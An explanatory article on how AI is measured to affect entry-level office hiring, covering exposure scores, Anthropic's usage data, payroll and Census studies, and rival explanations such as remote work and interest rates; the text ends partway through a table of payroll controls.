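# AI, Entry-Level Office Jobs and Access to the New Work Around AI

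## Entry-level office work and how AI's effect on it is measured

Entry-level office jobs are jobs in which people with little or no experience start careers in knowledge work, which is paid work that consists mainly of handling information. Junior analysts, trainee accountants, first-line customer support agents and newly hired programmers hold such jobs. Since November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, software that can write, summarise and program has become cheap and common. Over the same years, young people in the occupations where that software is most useful have fared worse than their peers, and economists disagree about how much of this AI caused. Companies are also advertising new jobs around AI, and who can get them is disputed. Most of the evidence is American, and much of the disagreement is about measurement.

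### What juniors do, and how they are faring

Junior office workers spend much of their day on the routine parts of other people's projects, such as looking things up, tidying figures and writing first drafts for senior colleagues to correct. *What is really happening to jobs?* (Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal, 2026), a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes these roles as routine research, analysis and writing that AI can now largely do. Beginners also rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, because they have not had time to acquire the tacit knowledge that comes only from doing the work. Language models learn from written text, so their strengths overlap more with a beginner's than with an experienced worker's. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson makes this point in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (Gaines,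 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR.

An employer who hires a junior gets some output now and also provides training, since senior staff spend time correcting the junior's work. For the junior, the training may be worth more than the wage because it leads to the next job. Entrepreneur's *How Today's Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years* cites research suggesting that early career setbacks may reduce earnings for a decade or more.

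The usual measure of how beginners are doing is the unemployment rate of recent graduates, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes every quarter for people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 5.2%, its lowest in more than a year, according to the local news report *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). The rate for all workers was 4.2%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment rate little changed at 4.2 percent in September 2026*. Recent graduates used to have the lower rate. Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, dates the reversal to early 2019, before both the pandemic and ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain the whole gap. The gap widened later, as the graduate rate rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026. In the latest quarter, 42.5% of recent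 graduates worked in occupations that do not normally require a degree, which the New York Fed calls underemployment.

These figures are a rough guide to entry-level office work, because a 27-year-old graduate may have five years' experience and many graduates never work in an office. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute think tank, found that in the year to March 2026 private education and health services employed 21.6% of young graduates, professional and business services 18.5%, finance 8.9% and the information sector only 2.3%.

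Economists call the present American labour market "low-hire, low-fire". Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that in October 2026 employers hired new workers at a monthly rate of 3.4% of employment and laid off 1%, near a historic low, while 2.1% of workers quit. Because few people lose or leave their jobs, few positions open up, which suits people who already have a job but makes it hard to find a first one. According to EPI, the twelve-month average hiring rate has fallen to levels last seen in 2013 and 2014, when the country was still recovering from the Great Recession.

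The headline unemployment rate is a poor guide to such a market. It fell to 4.0% in November 2026 even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

### Exposure scores

To find out whether AI is behind any of this, researchers first need to sort occupations by how much AI could affect them, which they do with an AI exposure score. The best-known score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

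They started from O\*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations through lists of tasks, 19,265 in the version they used. Human annotators, and separately OpenAI's model GPT-4, gave every task one of three labels. A task gets the label E1 if a worker with a large language model (the type of text-generating system behind ChatGPT) could finish it in half the time or less with no loss of quality. It gets E2 if the model alone would not be enough but software built around it would save that much time, for instance a tool that can search the firm's files. All other tasks get E0. The score known as beta counts an E2 task as half an E1 task:

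beta = share of tasks labelled E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks labelled E2

Take an invented occupation, the claims assistant at an insurance company, with five tasks of equal weight.

| Task | Label | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Draft letters to customers | E1 | 1 |
| Summarise long policy documents | E1 | 1 |
| Check a claim against the firm's records | E2 | 0.5 |
| Compile the monthly claims report | E2 | 0.5 |
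| Inspect damaged goods on site | E0 | 0 |

The points add up to 3, and 3 divided by 5 gives a beta of 0.6. The choice to count E2 tasks as one half matters a good deal, since the score would be 0.4 if they counted for nothing and 0.8 if they counted in full. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a language model alone would speed up about 15% of all American work tasks, and that adding software would raise the share to between 47% and 56%. Much of that software did not yet exist in 2023. Now that AI agents are in daily use, the argument for counting E2 tasks in full is stronger.

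Researchers then rank occupations by score, often cut the ranking into fifths, and compare outcomes for workers at the top and bottom. The score doesn't predict those outcomes, because Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without separating tasks in which AI helps a worker from tasks in which it replaces one. With a beta of 0.6, the insurer might keep half its assistants, or keep them all and settle claims twice as fast.

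The scores also become outdated, because the government surveys each occupation for O\*NET only about every five years and the job may change in between. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored individual job adverts instead. They sampled 9.4 million of the more than 188 million American adverts posted between January 2021 and June 2025, used a language model to extract the tasks in each, and rated those tasks. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, 52% of the decline came from employers advertising a different mix of jobs, and about 39% from changes in the tasks within the same kind of job. A researcher with one fixed score per occupation would miss the changes within jobs. However, fixed scores have the advantage of describing jobs as they were before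 employers had reacted to the technology.

The various scores also disagree with one another. According to a research review for Brookings, a Washington think tank, several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure to AI but low on actual use, and the exposure measures themselves differ. When a study finds an effect with one score, it is worth checking whether the study also used a second.

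### Automating and complementary use

Exposure measures potential use. A widely cited source on actual use is the Economic Index from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic samples conversations with Claude, runs them through automated classifiers so that its staff need not read them, and matches each one to an O\*NET task. A classifier also labels how the user and the model divided the work. Conversations count as automation when the user hands over a task and takes the result, or only passes back error messages until the result works. They count as augmentation when the user revises a draft with Claude, asks it to explain something, or has it check work the user did alone. Plainer names for the two are automating use and complementary use.

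The split depends heavily on whose use is measured. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of business use through its programming interface, where a company's own software calls Claude, was automating, compared with about half of use on the Claude.ai website. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) wrote that complementary use had then risen slightly. The trade site PPC Land gives the website figures from that report as 53% of conversations in February 2026, up from 52% the previous November.

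In its June report, Anthropic (2026) used a finer measure, a rating from 1 to 5 of how much Claude decided for itself. Ratings averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool in which Claude works through long jobs with little supervision, than in the company's chat products. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same tasks. The difference was clearest for blog posts, where the median chat took 13 rounds of back-and-forth and the median Claude Code session took a single instruction. Whether AI complements or automates the writing of a blog post evidently depends on more than the task, so it can't be determined from a list of tasks.

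Anthropic has also used these data to rebuild the exposure score. Its "observed exposure" is the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude. In January 2026, Anthropic also weighted tasks by how often Claude succeeds at them and how much they matter to the job.

These data describe one company's customers, and computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude use but 4% of American employment. The conversations also show how the user works but not who else might have been given the task, which makes it harder to measure the effect on beginners. A lawyer who refines a memo with Claude is counted as a complementary user, though two years earlier she might have given that memo to a trainee.

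### Four kinds of data

Exposure scores need employment figures to go with them, and these come from four main places.

| Data | What researchers can see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records | Exact headcounts by age, occupation and employer, month by month | Firms with another payroll provider; anyone without a job |
| Household surveys | A representative sample of adults, in work or not | Detail: few respondents fall into any narrow group |
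| Online résumés | Whole careers, with job titles and employers | People who keep no profile or update it late |
| Job adverts | The tasks, skills and experience an employer asks for | Whether anyone got the job, and who |

The payroll records come mostly from ADP, a company that pays wages on behalf of other firms. The Stanford study that did most to start the debate uses these records. SIEPR notes that the sample behind the study's charts includes only firms that stayed with ADP for five years. The sample therefore leaves out start-ups and firms that closed. If young companies hire unusually many or unusually few beginners, the sample will not show it.

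The main household survey is the government's Current Population Survey (CPS), which also produces the official unemployment rate. It includes too few people in their early twenties in the most exposed fifth of occupations to give a steady monthly figure for that group. EPI therefore pools twelve months of answers, which makes it harder to tell when a change happened.

A second limitation of the survey is that statisticians assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so people who have never had a job are not assigned to one. SIEPR finds that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. This is good evidence against mass layoffs in exposed work, but much weaker evidence about graduates who were never hired into it. The official rate also excludes people who want a job but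 have given up looking. Including them raises the unemployment rate of recent graduates by nearly two percentage points, according to *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026).

Firms such as Revelio Labs collect résumé data from online profiles. These data are useful mainly because each profile names an employer, so researchers can compare a company's spending on AI with the people it hired, which they cannot do with a household survey. The data over-represent professionals who keep such profiles.

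Job adverts record employers' intentions to hire, and one advert may lead to ten hires or none. Adverts also don't give applicants' ages, so researchers infer that a job is junior from its title or the years of experience required. Vacancies and hires can easily diverge. In October 2026, Irwin found that the government's survey of employers showed 214,000 more openings than a month earlier but no change in the hiring rate.

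### Comparing trends

Most studies apply difference-in-differences to the scores and employment figures, comparing the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. For example, if employment of young people in exposed occupations fell from 100 to 90 in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, while employment of young people in unexposed occupations rose from 100 to 104, the difference-in-differences would be −10 − 4 = −14. One can also express the result as a kept-pace gap, the difference between actual employment and what it would have been had the group grown as fast as the comparison group. Here, 90 is about 13% below 104.

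The −14 measures AI's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Comparing them in the years before ChatGPT's release partly tests this assumption. If the exposed group had already shrunk from 108 to 100 over the previous three years, while the other had grown from 98 to 100, the difference-in-differences for that period would be −10, and chatbots would have caused none of it. If this pre-trend would have continued unchanged, AI accounts for at most 4 of the 14 points. If it had a temporary cause that was about to pass, AI could account for more. These figures alone can't show which is true, and much of the argument among economists is about this step. According to Brookings, research on job adverts finds that the decline in exposed occupations began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Rising interest rates and the spread of remote work are the main rival explanations.

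The choice of comparison group matters as much. Older workers in the same occupation face the same technology and customers, but a general hiring slump hurts beginners more, so comparing them with older workers can make the slump look like an effect of AI. Young people in other occupations face the same slump, but their industries may have done better in recent years for reasons unrelated to AI. Fairlie and Wu compared recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 with that of older graduates and then with that of young people without degrees, and found no significant relative rise in either case. Because they used the CPS, they could have missed a modest effect.

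### Jobs around AI

These methods track occupations that already existed, so they miss some of the demand for labour that AI creates. An AI-adjacent role is a job that exists or has grown because of AI. Engineers and researchers build the models, while consultants and in-house specialists install them in firms and teach staff to use them. Data labellers write, rate or correct the examples from which models learn, often as freelancers paid by the hour or the task. Testers and reviewers check what the models produce, and electricians, technicians and construction crews build and run the data centres. Some of these jobs have titles that do not appear in earlier occupational records. Brookings notes that such new jobs added to employment in past waves of technology, particularly where the technology helped workers more than it replaced them. Much of the other work is of a kind that existed before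 AI. Official statistics count an electrician at a data centre as an electrician, so estimates of the number of AI-adjacent jobs rely largely on job titles and the wording of adverts.

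## The case that AI is already reducing junior hiring

Economists who hold this view start from the overlap between beginners' work and what language models do well, which lets a firm leave a junior post empty and give the work to senior staff who use AI. Fortune (2026) describes AI as absorbing tasks before it absorbs jobs, beginning with tasks that don't require years of experience. Firms can do this without layoffs, so the loss falls on the people they would have hired next.

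The main evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford working paper first released in August 2025 and revised in August 2026. Some economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas hold a similar view. In *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, Smith (2026) judges that generative AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can complete more efficiently than people. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Dodini and Smith find from millions of online adverts that generative AI is reshaping labour demand in Texas.

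### The payroll study

ADP runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors use the firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, giving them between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They include only full-time workers under 70. ADP's researchers match more than 7,000 standard job titles to official occupation codes. About 30% of workers have no job title on file, and for these the authors use the worker's title from another month where they can. They then count workers by age group in each fifth of the beta ranking. To see what happened before ChatGPT, they use a smaller set of firms with records going back to January 2018.

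They report six facts:

1. AI has not caused widespread job loss. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
2. Young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind. The kept-pace gap for 22- to 25-year-olds, measured against people of the same age in less exposed occupations, is 19%. Among experienced workers the authors find nothing similar.
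3. The gap has widened since the authors first reported it.
4. It comes mainly from fewer hires, and not from more departures.
5. The declines are in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks. Where AI mostly helps the worker, employment is flat or rising.
6. Base pay has moved much less than employment.

### Working out the 19%

Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. The exposed group is therefore about 19% smaller than it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of that gap comes from the decline in the exposed occupations and half from growth in the others.

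The two most exposed fifths of occupations held about 57% of the age group's jobs in November 2022, so their decline alone reduced the group's total employment by roughly 6%. Growth in other occupations offset most of that loss, leaving the group's employment down 1.9%. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same two exposed fifths grew by about 10%. Much of the case rests on this contrast between age groups.

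The headline figure was lower in earlier versions. It was 13% with data to July 2025, and in November Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) reported 16%. Both figures came from regressions that compared more and less exposed jobs inside the same firm in the same month, so anything that hit a whole firm, such as the loss of a big customer, cancelled out. The researchers now lead with the simpler kept-pace gap, arguing that it needs no modelling choices. That gap was already 15% in July 2025. Of the six-point rise from 13% to 19%, two points come from the change of measure and four from eleven more months of data.

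The simpler measure also doesn't control for shocks to particular firms, and the within-firm estimates have become less solid. They now use a better match between ADP's job titles and exposure scores. Under the August 2025 rules for selecting firms, the current data show a decline of 5.3 log points (close to a percentage when changes are small) for young workers in the most exposed fifth. The original estimate was 11.7, and the new one is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimated decline for the second most exposed fifth rose from 10.5 to 12.8 log points. Looser rules, which let in more firms, give significant declines in both fifths, of 6.8 and 11.3 log points respectively. Within firms, the decline is now larger in the second most exposed fifth than in the most exposed one, which is hard to explain if exposure causes the decline.

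### Fewer hires

A group's headcount can fall because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker is on a firm's payroll in one month but was not the month before, and a separation when the reverse happens. They total each over twelve months and divide by the headcount a year earlier. Since 2022 both rates have fallen for all ages, as expected in a low-hire, low-fire market. Among young workers, separation rates fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere, whereas layoffs would have raised them. Young workers' hiring rates in highly exposed and other occupations, however, diverged after 2022. The researchers also checked whether young workers were turning 26 or moving to less exposed occupations at an unusual rate, and found no meaningful change in either.

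A general hiring slump could produce some of this without AI. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to start them at 22 or later, and headcount in that age group depends heavily on new hires. The authors reply that the same divergence appears in occupations that do not require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, though the younger group is small and its numbers are volatile. They also cite contrary evidence on exits from a Californian study, which found suggestive signs of more layoffs among AI-exposed workers with degrees.

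In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Modestino and Cheng (2026) use nearly all online vacancies in the United States and find that adverts for junior software developers fell by 14–15% relative to adverts for senior ones after ChatGPT's release. The drop was smaller in related technical occupations, and there was none in mechanical engineering. Employers also began to ask for more experience, mostly within the same job titles, so a title can still appear in the statistics after it has stopped being open to beginners. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) link slower junior hiring at firms to the adoption of generative AI.

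### Automating use

If AI is the cause, young workers should fare worst where people hand whole tasks to it. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues took three measures for each occupation from Anthropic's index: how much people use Claude for its tasks, how much of that use is automating, and how much is complementary. They related all three at once to the change in employment between November 2022 and June 2026, separately for each age group. The table shows the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, associated with scoring one standard deviation higher on each measure. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical occupation lies from the average.

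| Age | Automating use | Complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4* |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Automating use is associated with a decline of about 10 points among the youngest workers, and the association fades steadily with age. Complementary use is associated with modest growth among workers in their forties. The figure for the youngest is −8.4 with later releases of Anthropic's data, which cover business use as well as chat. The paper presents this age pattern as its most direct evidence on the mechanism. The evidence is strong because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates should hurt 23-year-olds more in occupations whose tasks people delegate to Claude.

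The evidence has weaknesses too. Anthropic measured this use from 2025 onward, after the gap had opened, so firms already short of juniors may have turned to Claude for the work juniors would have done. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, similarly compared automating and complementary use with data from the government's household survey. Their estimate had the same sign but was too imprecise to rule out zero, and it was sensitive to earlier trends.

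Differences between states give some further support. In ADP's data, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the labour force. The decline was smallest in the states where people use it least. Heavy use may go with other features of a state, such as its industries.

### Pay

In the ADP records, base pay after inflation follows similar paths across ages and levels of exposure to AI, although falling demand for juniors might be expected to lower their pay. Average pay can mislead, because a firm that stops hiring beginners is left with longer-serving and better-paid staff, so the paper also covers two narrower groups. Among workers who stayed with the same firm, base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at every age. Among young new hires, starting pay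 had no clear relation to exposure. One possible explanation is that employers are slow to change salaries. Another is that AI takes over simple tasks in some jobs, leaving more expert and better-paid work, and expert tasks in others, so that the effects on pay cancel out. The records also exclude bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which matter most in the high-paid jobs that are most exposed.

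The records also can't be used to track graduates who never get an office job and take a worse one. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) instead gives each college major an exposure score, which is the average score of the occupations its recent graduates had entered. The scores are based on jobs graduates took before the technology spread, so later changes in hiring cannot distort them. According to the Census Bureau's summary of the paper, initial employment among the most exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points, and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Salaries within exposed jobs can therefore hold steady while the young people who trained for those jobs suffer a sizeable loss.

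### Codified and tacit knowledge

These economists suggest that AI substitutes for codified knowledge and complements tacit knowledge. A new accountant knows the depreciation rules from a textbook, and a language model can supply them too. A partner knows which clients' figures need a second look, and can check more of them when AI does the preparation. Demand therefore shifts from the beginner to the partner, even though both work in the same occupation. This would explain the age pattern and why there was no decline among experienced workers.

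Wage data fit the idea that AI is reducing junior hiring. Davis (2026), in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, reasoned that if AI simply automated jobs, both wages and employment in exposed work would fall. According to the local news site Dallas Express, he found that average weekly pay had risen 8.5% in the most exposed industries since the autumn of 2022, against 7.5% nationally, while the employment declines were mostly among workers under 25. He also found that the pay premium for experience was growing in exposed occupations. The comparison of average pay is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average rises automatically when an industry hires fewer low-paid juniors.

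The Stanford study's direct test of the theory is weak. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations by how much codified and tacit knowledge they require. Among the youngest workers, employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. Among older workers, it grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. After controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the result for older workers remains statistically significant, but the result for young workers does not. The slower growth for young workers may therefore reflect a general decline in jobs for graduates rather than the effect the theory predicts.

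The paper also describes its index in two ways. In the main text, the index is built from the education, experience and on-the-job training an occupation requires, together with O\*NET's descriptions of its knowledge and activities. In the appendix, a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, scores 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on codified and on tacit knowledge. The model's instructions list programming, law and medicine as codified and customer service as tacit, but customer support is one of the two occupations the paper singles out when describing the decline in early-career jobs. The model may have scored support agents differently from customer service in general, but the example shows how much the index depends on judgements about what counts as tacit.

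Education poses the same problem for the headline result. Adjusting for each occupation's share of graduates shrinks the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths from about 18 percentage points to 9. If something other than AI has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better estimate. If AI hurts graduates because it replicates what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The paper gives both figures as the ends of a range.

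### The Census Bureau's records of hiring

ADP's customers are not a random sample of employers, so it matters whether official records show the same pattern. American employers send wage records to state agencies every quarter, and the Census Bureau uses these records to build data that link workers to their employers (Equitable Growth, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, 2026). Tucker (2026), in *You’re (not) Hired*, used tabulations of these data for workers aged 22 to 24, grouped by industry and state. The records do not give occupations, so Tucker measures exposure to AI by industry.

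In the most exposed fifth of these groups, early-career employment fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, after statistical adjustment, while in less exposed industries it was stable. Tucker identifies a drop in hires as the main cause, and found the same association in most sectors of the economy. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but it measures hires as a share of junior staff, so it can recover without the lost openings returning if the junior workforce shrinks. For example, if a firm has 200 juniors and hires 80 a year, its hiring rate is 40%. If it cuts hiring to 60 and its junior staff shrinks to 150, the rate is again 40%, with a quarter fewer openings.

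Tucker also estimated how much of this the Federal Reserve could have caused by raising interest rates. Monetary policy shocks through 2023 may account for up to one quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment through the second quarter of 2025, which would be up to about 3 points of the 12%. He found that highly exposed industries are not especially sensitive to interest rates on average, and that monetary policy does not explain how quickly hires fell.

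However, it is hard to explain why hiring fell so quickly. Tucker dates the drop to immediately after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. In the surveys that Dodini and Smith cite, 40% of Texas firms used AI in the spring of 2024 and two thirds did two years later. Employers may have cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work, but the records don't cover employers' expectations. Some of Tucker's estimates also show the trend changing earlier, around the start of the pandemic.

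The household survey shows different timing. Meng and Chen compared the employment of workers aged 22 to 25 with that of workers aged 30 to 49, in exposed and other occupations. They found almost no relative decline for young workers in exposed occupations up to June 2025, but a decline of 12.7 log points from July 2025 to September 2026. Even then, the number of young people in exposed occupations had barely changed, while employment had grown by about 8% both among young people in other occupations and among older workers in exposed ones. When they gave each occupation in each state equal weight, the relative decline shrank to 2 log points, too small to distinguish from chance.

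### Hires, exits and employers' motives

The claim that the decline comes from hiring depends partly on what counts as a hire. Meng and Chen used the same Census data as Tucker, with figures to the end of 2025. They measured how far employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries had fallen behind that in other industries, and subtracted the same difference for workers aged 35 to 44. They then split the result into hires and exits under two definitions. The first counts every hire and exit in a quarter, so someone who starts in February and leaves in March counts as both. The second counts only hires who are still employed at the end of the quarter and exits from jobs held at its start, so that person counts as neither.

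| Contribution to the relative decline, in log points | Every hire and exit | Only jobs that last past the quarter's end or began before it |
|---|---|---|
| Hires | −4.6 | −14.8 |
| Exits | −19.1 | −8.9 |
| Both together | −23.7 | −23.7 |

Workers moving from one age group to the next, and small differences in definition, reduce the total to 17.8. Hires account for about a fifth of the combined effect in one column and more than three fifths in the other, although both columns cover the same workers. Tucker's count of hires uses the narrower definition, which gives hiring the larger role.

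Even with a perfect count, researchers would not know why an employer acted. If a junior analyst leaves and the firm doesn't replace her, AI may now do her work, the firm may have lost a client, borrowing may have become more expensive, or a manager may be waiting to see what next year's models can do. Each case appears in the records as one exit and no hire. In the data, a hiring freeze can also look much like the effect of a rule that protects senior staff when a firm shrinks, and Meng and Chen point to Swedish research that offers legal protection by seniority as an alternative explanation for the age pattern. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need records of individual decisions to recruit, replace or dismiss, linked to a measure of AI use taken before each decision.

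Meng and Chen applied the same exposure ranking to earlier downturns and found relative declines in young workers' employment in exposed industries of 16.8 log points after the 2001 recession and 19.3 after the 2008–2009 recession, close to the recent 17.8. Declines of this size have therefore happened without chatbots. But in both earlier episodes older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, whereas their employment has recently held steady or risen slightly. The recent gap is also well outside the range Meng and Chen found in periods without a recession. The AI explanation would predict a recession-sized loss among young workers without a recession, but this pattern does not show that AI caused the loss.

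In a further check, the exposure scores were randomly reassigned 999 times among industries within the same broad sector. About 12% of these shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the real one. Differences between sectors, which have many causes, may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of exposure.

### Limits on the causal claim

On whether AI is causing the changes, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors write in their plain-language summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), "We cannot yet answer that question definitively." They describe their facts as early indicators. The gap remains in their tests for interest rates, remote work and a slump confined to technology firms, but they acknowledge that exposed and unexposed occupations were already on different paths before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic.

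They also report that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth from 2022 to 2024, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in ADP's records for the same period was 13.2 points. The two sources disagree most in education, health and public administration, where young people's employment grew much faster in exposed occupations according to the survey and somewhat more slowly according to ADP. The sources almost agree in professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in ADP's records. Those industries contain much of the office work at issue here, so the finding looks firmer for entry-level office jobs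 than for young workers as a whole. A recent revision of the survey's population weights may also explain part of the discrepancy.

Other researchers cannot fully check the payroll results because ADP's records are confidential. ADP helps fund the Stanford laboratory where the authors work, and it can review the paper to prevent the release of confidential information. The authors publish results by occupation every month, so outsiders can follow the trend. These results cannot show whether some of the jobs missing from ADP's sample have moved to firms outside it, such as start-ups. Census records cover far more employers than ADP's but do not give occupations.

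## The case that remote work, interest rates and over-hiring explain the fall

At about the time ChatGPT appeared, many American employers made remote work permanent after the pandemic, the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, and technology companies ended a long run of hiring. These changes affected office occupations most, and those occupations also score highest on AI exposure. Economists who favour these explanations generally accept that young people in exposed jobs have lost ground. But they argue that the exposure score partly measures other things, so a researcher who uses it alone will attribute the effects of remote work or higher interest rates to AI.

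They also think the fall began too early for AI to have caused it. In Gaines's report for NPR, the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work.

### Remote work

Firms hire beginners partly for the work they will be able to do in a few years, and beginners learn much of their trade from the people around them. When a team works from home, senior staff need more time to supervise a junior, and the junior takes longer to become useful. This makes experienced recruits more attractive to firms, regardless of what AI can do.

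Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, compare this explanation with the AI explanation, using 243 million new hires from online résumés and 407 million job adverts from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. In all four countries the junior share of new hires began falling in late 2022 and reached roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. They scored each occupation on AI exposure, using the measure from Eloundou and colleagues, and on remote work, using the share of its adverts in 2021 and 2022 that offered some remote or hybrid work. Across 683 occupations the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both lists, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

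The table shows how many percentage points further the junior share of new hires fell from 2023 onward in occupations one standard deviation higher on each score.

| Score and level of comparison | Entered alone | Both scores entered |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, by state and occupation | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI exposure, by state and occupation | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Remote work, within firms | −1.88 | −1.57 |
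| AI exposure, within firms | −1.59 | −0.45 |

The remote-work score and the AI score each appear to explain the fall when entered alone. When both are in the model, the remote-work estimate barely changes, while the AI estimate shrinks by about 70% and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the share of adverts that ask for three years' experience or less, the AI estimate changes sign. Taken at face value, the remote-work estimate means that by 2025 about one in 20 hires of financial analysts had switched from junior to senior, relative to hiring of carpenters.

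The result held when Lambert and Schindler dropped each broad group of occupations in turn, and in 22 of 24 combinations when they swapped in other measures of AI exposure and remote work. British hiring was a partial exception, since AI exposure still predicted a fall in one of the two comparisons there. Among firms with similar scores on both measures, those that had actually advertised remote work in 2021 or 2022 later cut junior hires and low-experience adverts by about 0.7 to 1.2 points more than those that had not.

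The data record which employers offered remote work but not which firms used AI, so AI is measured by what a model could in principle do. A poorly measured cause tends to look weaker than a well-measured one, even when both are real. Lambert and Schindler tested for this by simulating a world in which AI caused the entire fall and adding random error to its score. The error had to be as large as the real variation in the score before remote work wrongly appeared to be the cause in even 5% of simulations. But another of their checks casts doubt on the assumption that the error is random. When they used three AI indices to correct one another, the implied reliability ranged from −11 to +5, whereas random error would have put every figure between 0 and 1. The indices evidently differ in systematic ways that the simulation does not cover.

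A second group of economists reached a similar view from unemployment data. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, found that unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, while that of older graduates slipped from 1.9% to 1.8%. The rise came from occupations that can be done from home, such as software engineering. In those occupations, young people's unemployment rose by almost a percentage point between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. In occupations that must be done in person, such as mechanical engineering, the gap between young and old widened in 2020 but soon closed again. They calculate that remote work can explain 64% of the rise among young graduates, though they call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and the total rise is only about half a percentage point. The difference between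 young and old remained when they held AI exposure constant.

They also had records from one Fortune 500 company. It hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and went back to hiring them when the offices reopened, except on teams spread over several sites, where it still preferred experienced people. This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, because both kinds of team were in the same company under the same general circumstances, but it comes from a single employer. In Michigan Public's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates* (2026), Harrington stresses that the story could change over the next few years as AI develops.

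### The reply from payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP's records to test remote work and the other rival explanations. They compared the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds between November 2022 and June 2026 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the change in the least exposed fifth. They then added controls to compare occupations that were alike in the respect named in the table. The table gives the remaining gap in percentage points for firms with records since 2018 (the main sample for this test) and for firms with records since 2021.

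| Control added | Since 2018 | Since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work (Lambert and Schindler's score) | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Remote work (whether the job can be done at home) | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1* | −5.9* |
| Interest rates, remote work and graduates together | −8.0* | −5.1* |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

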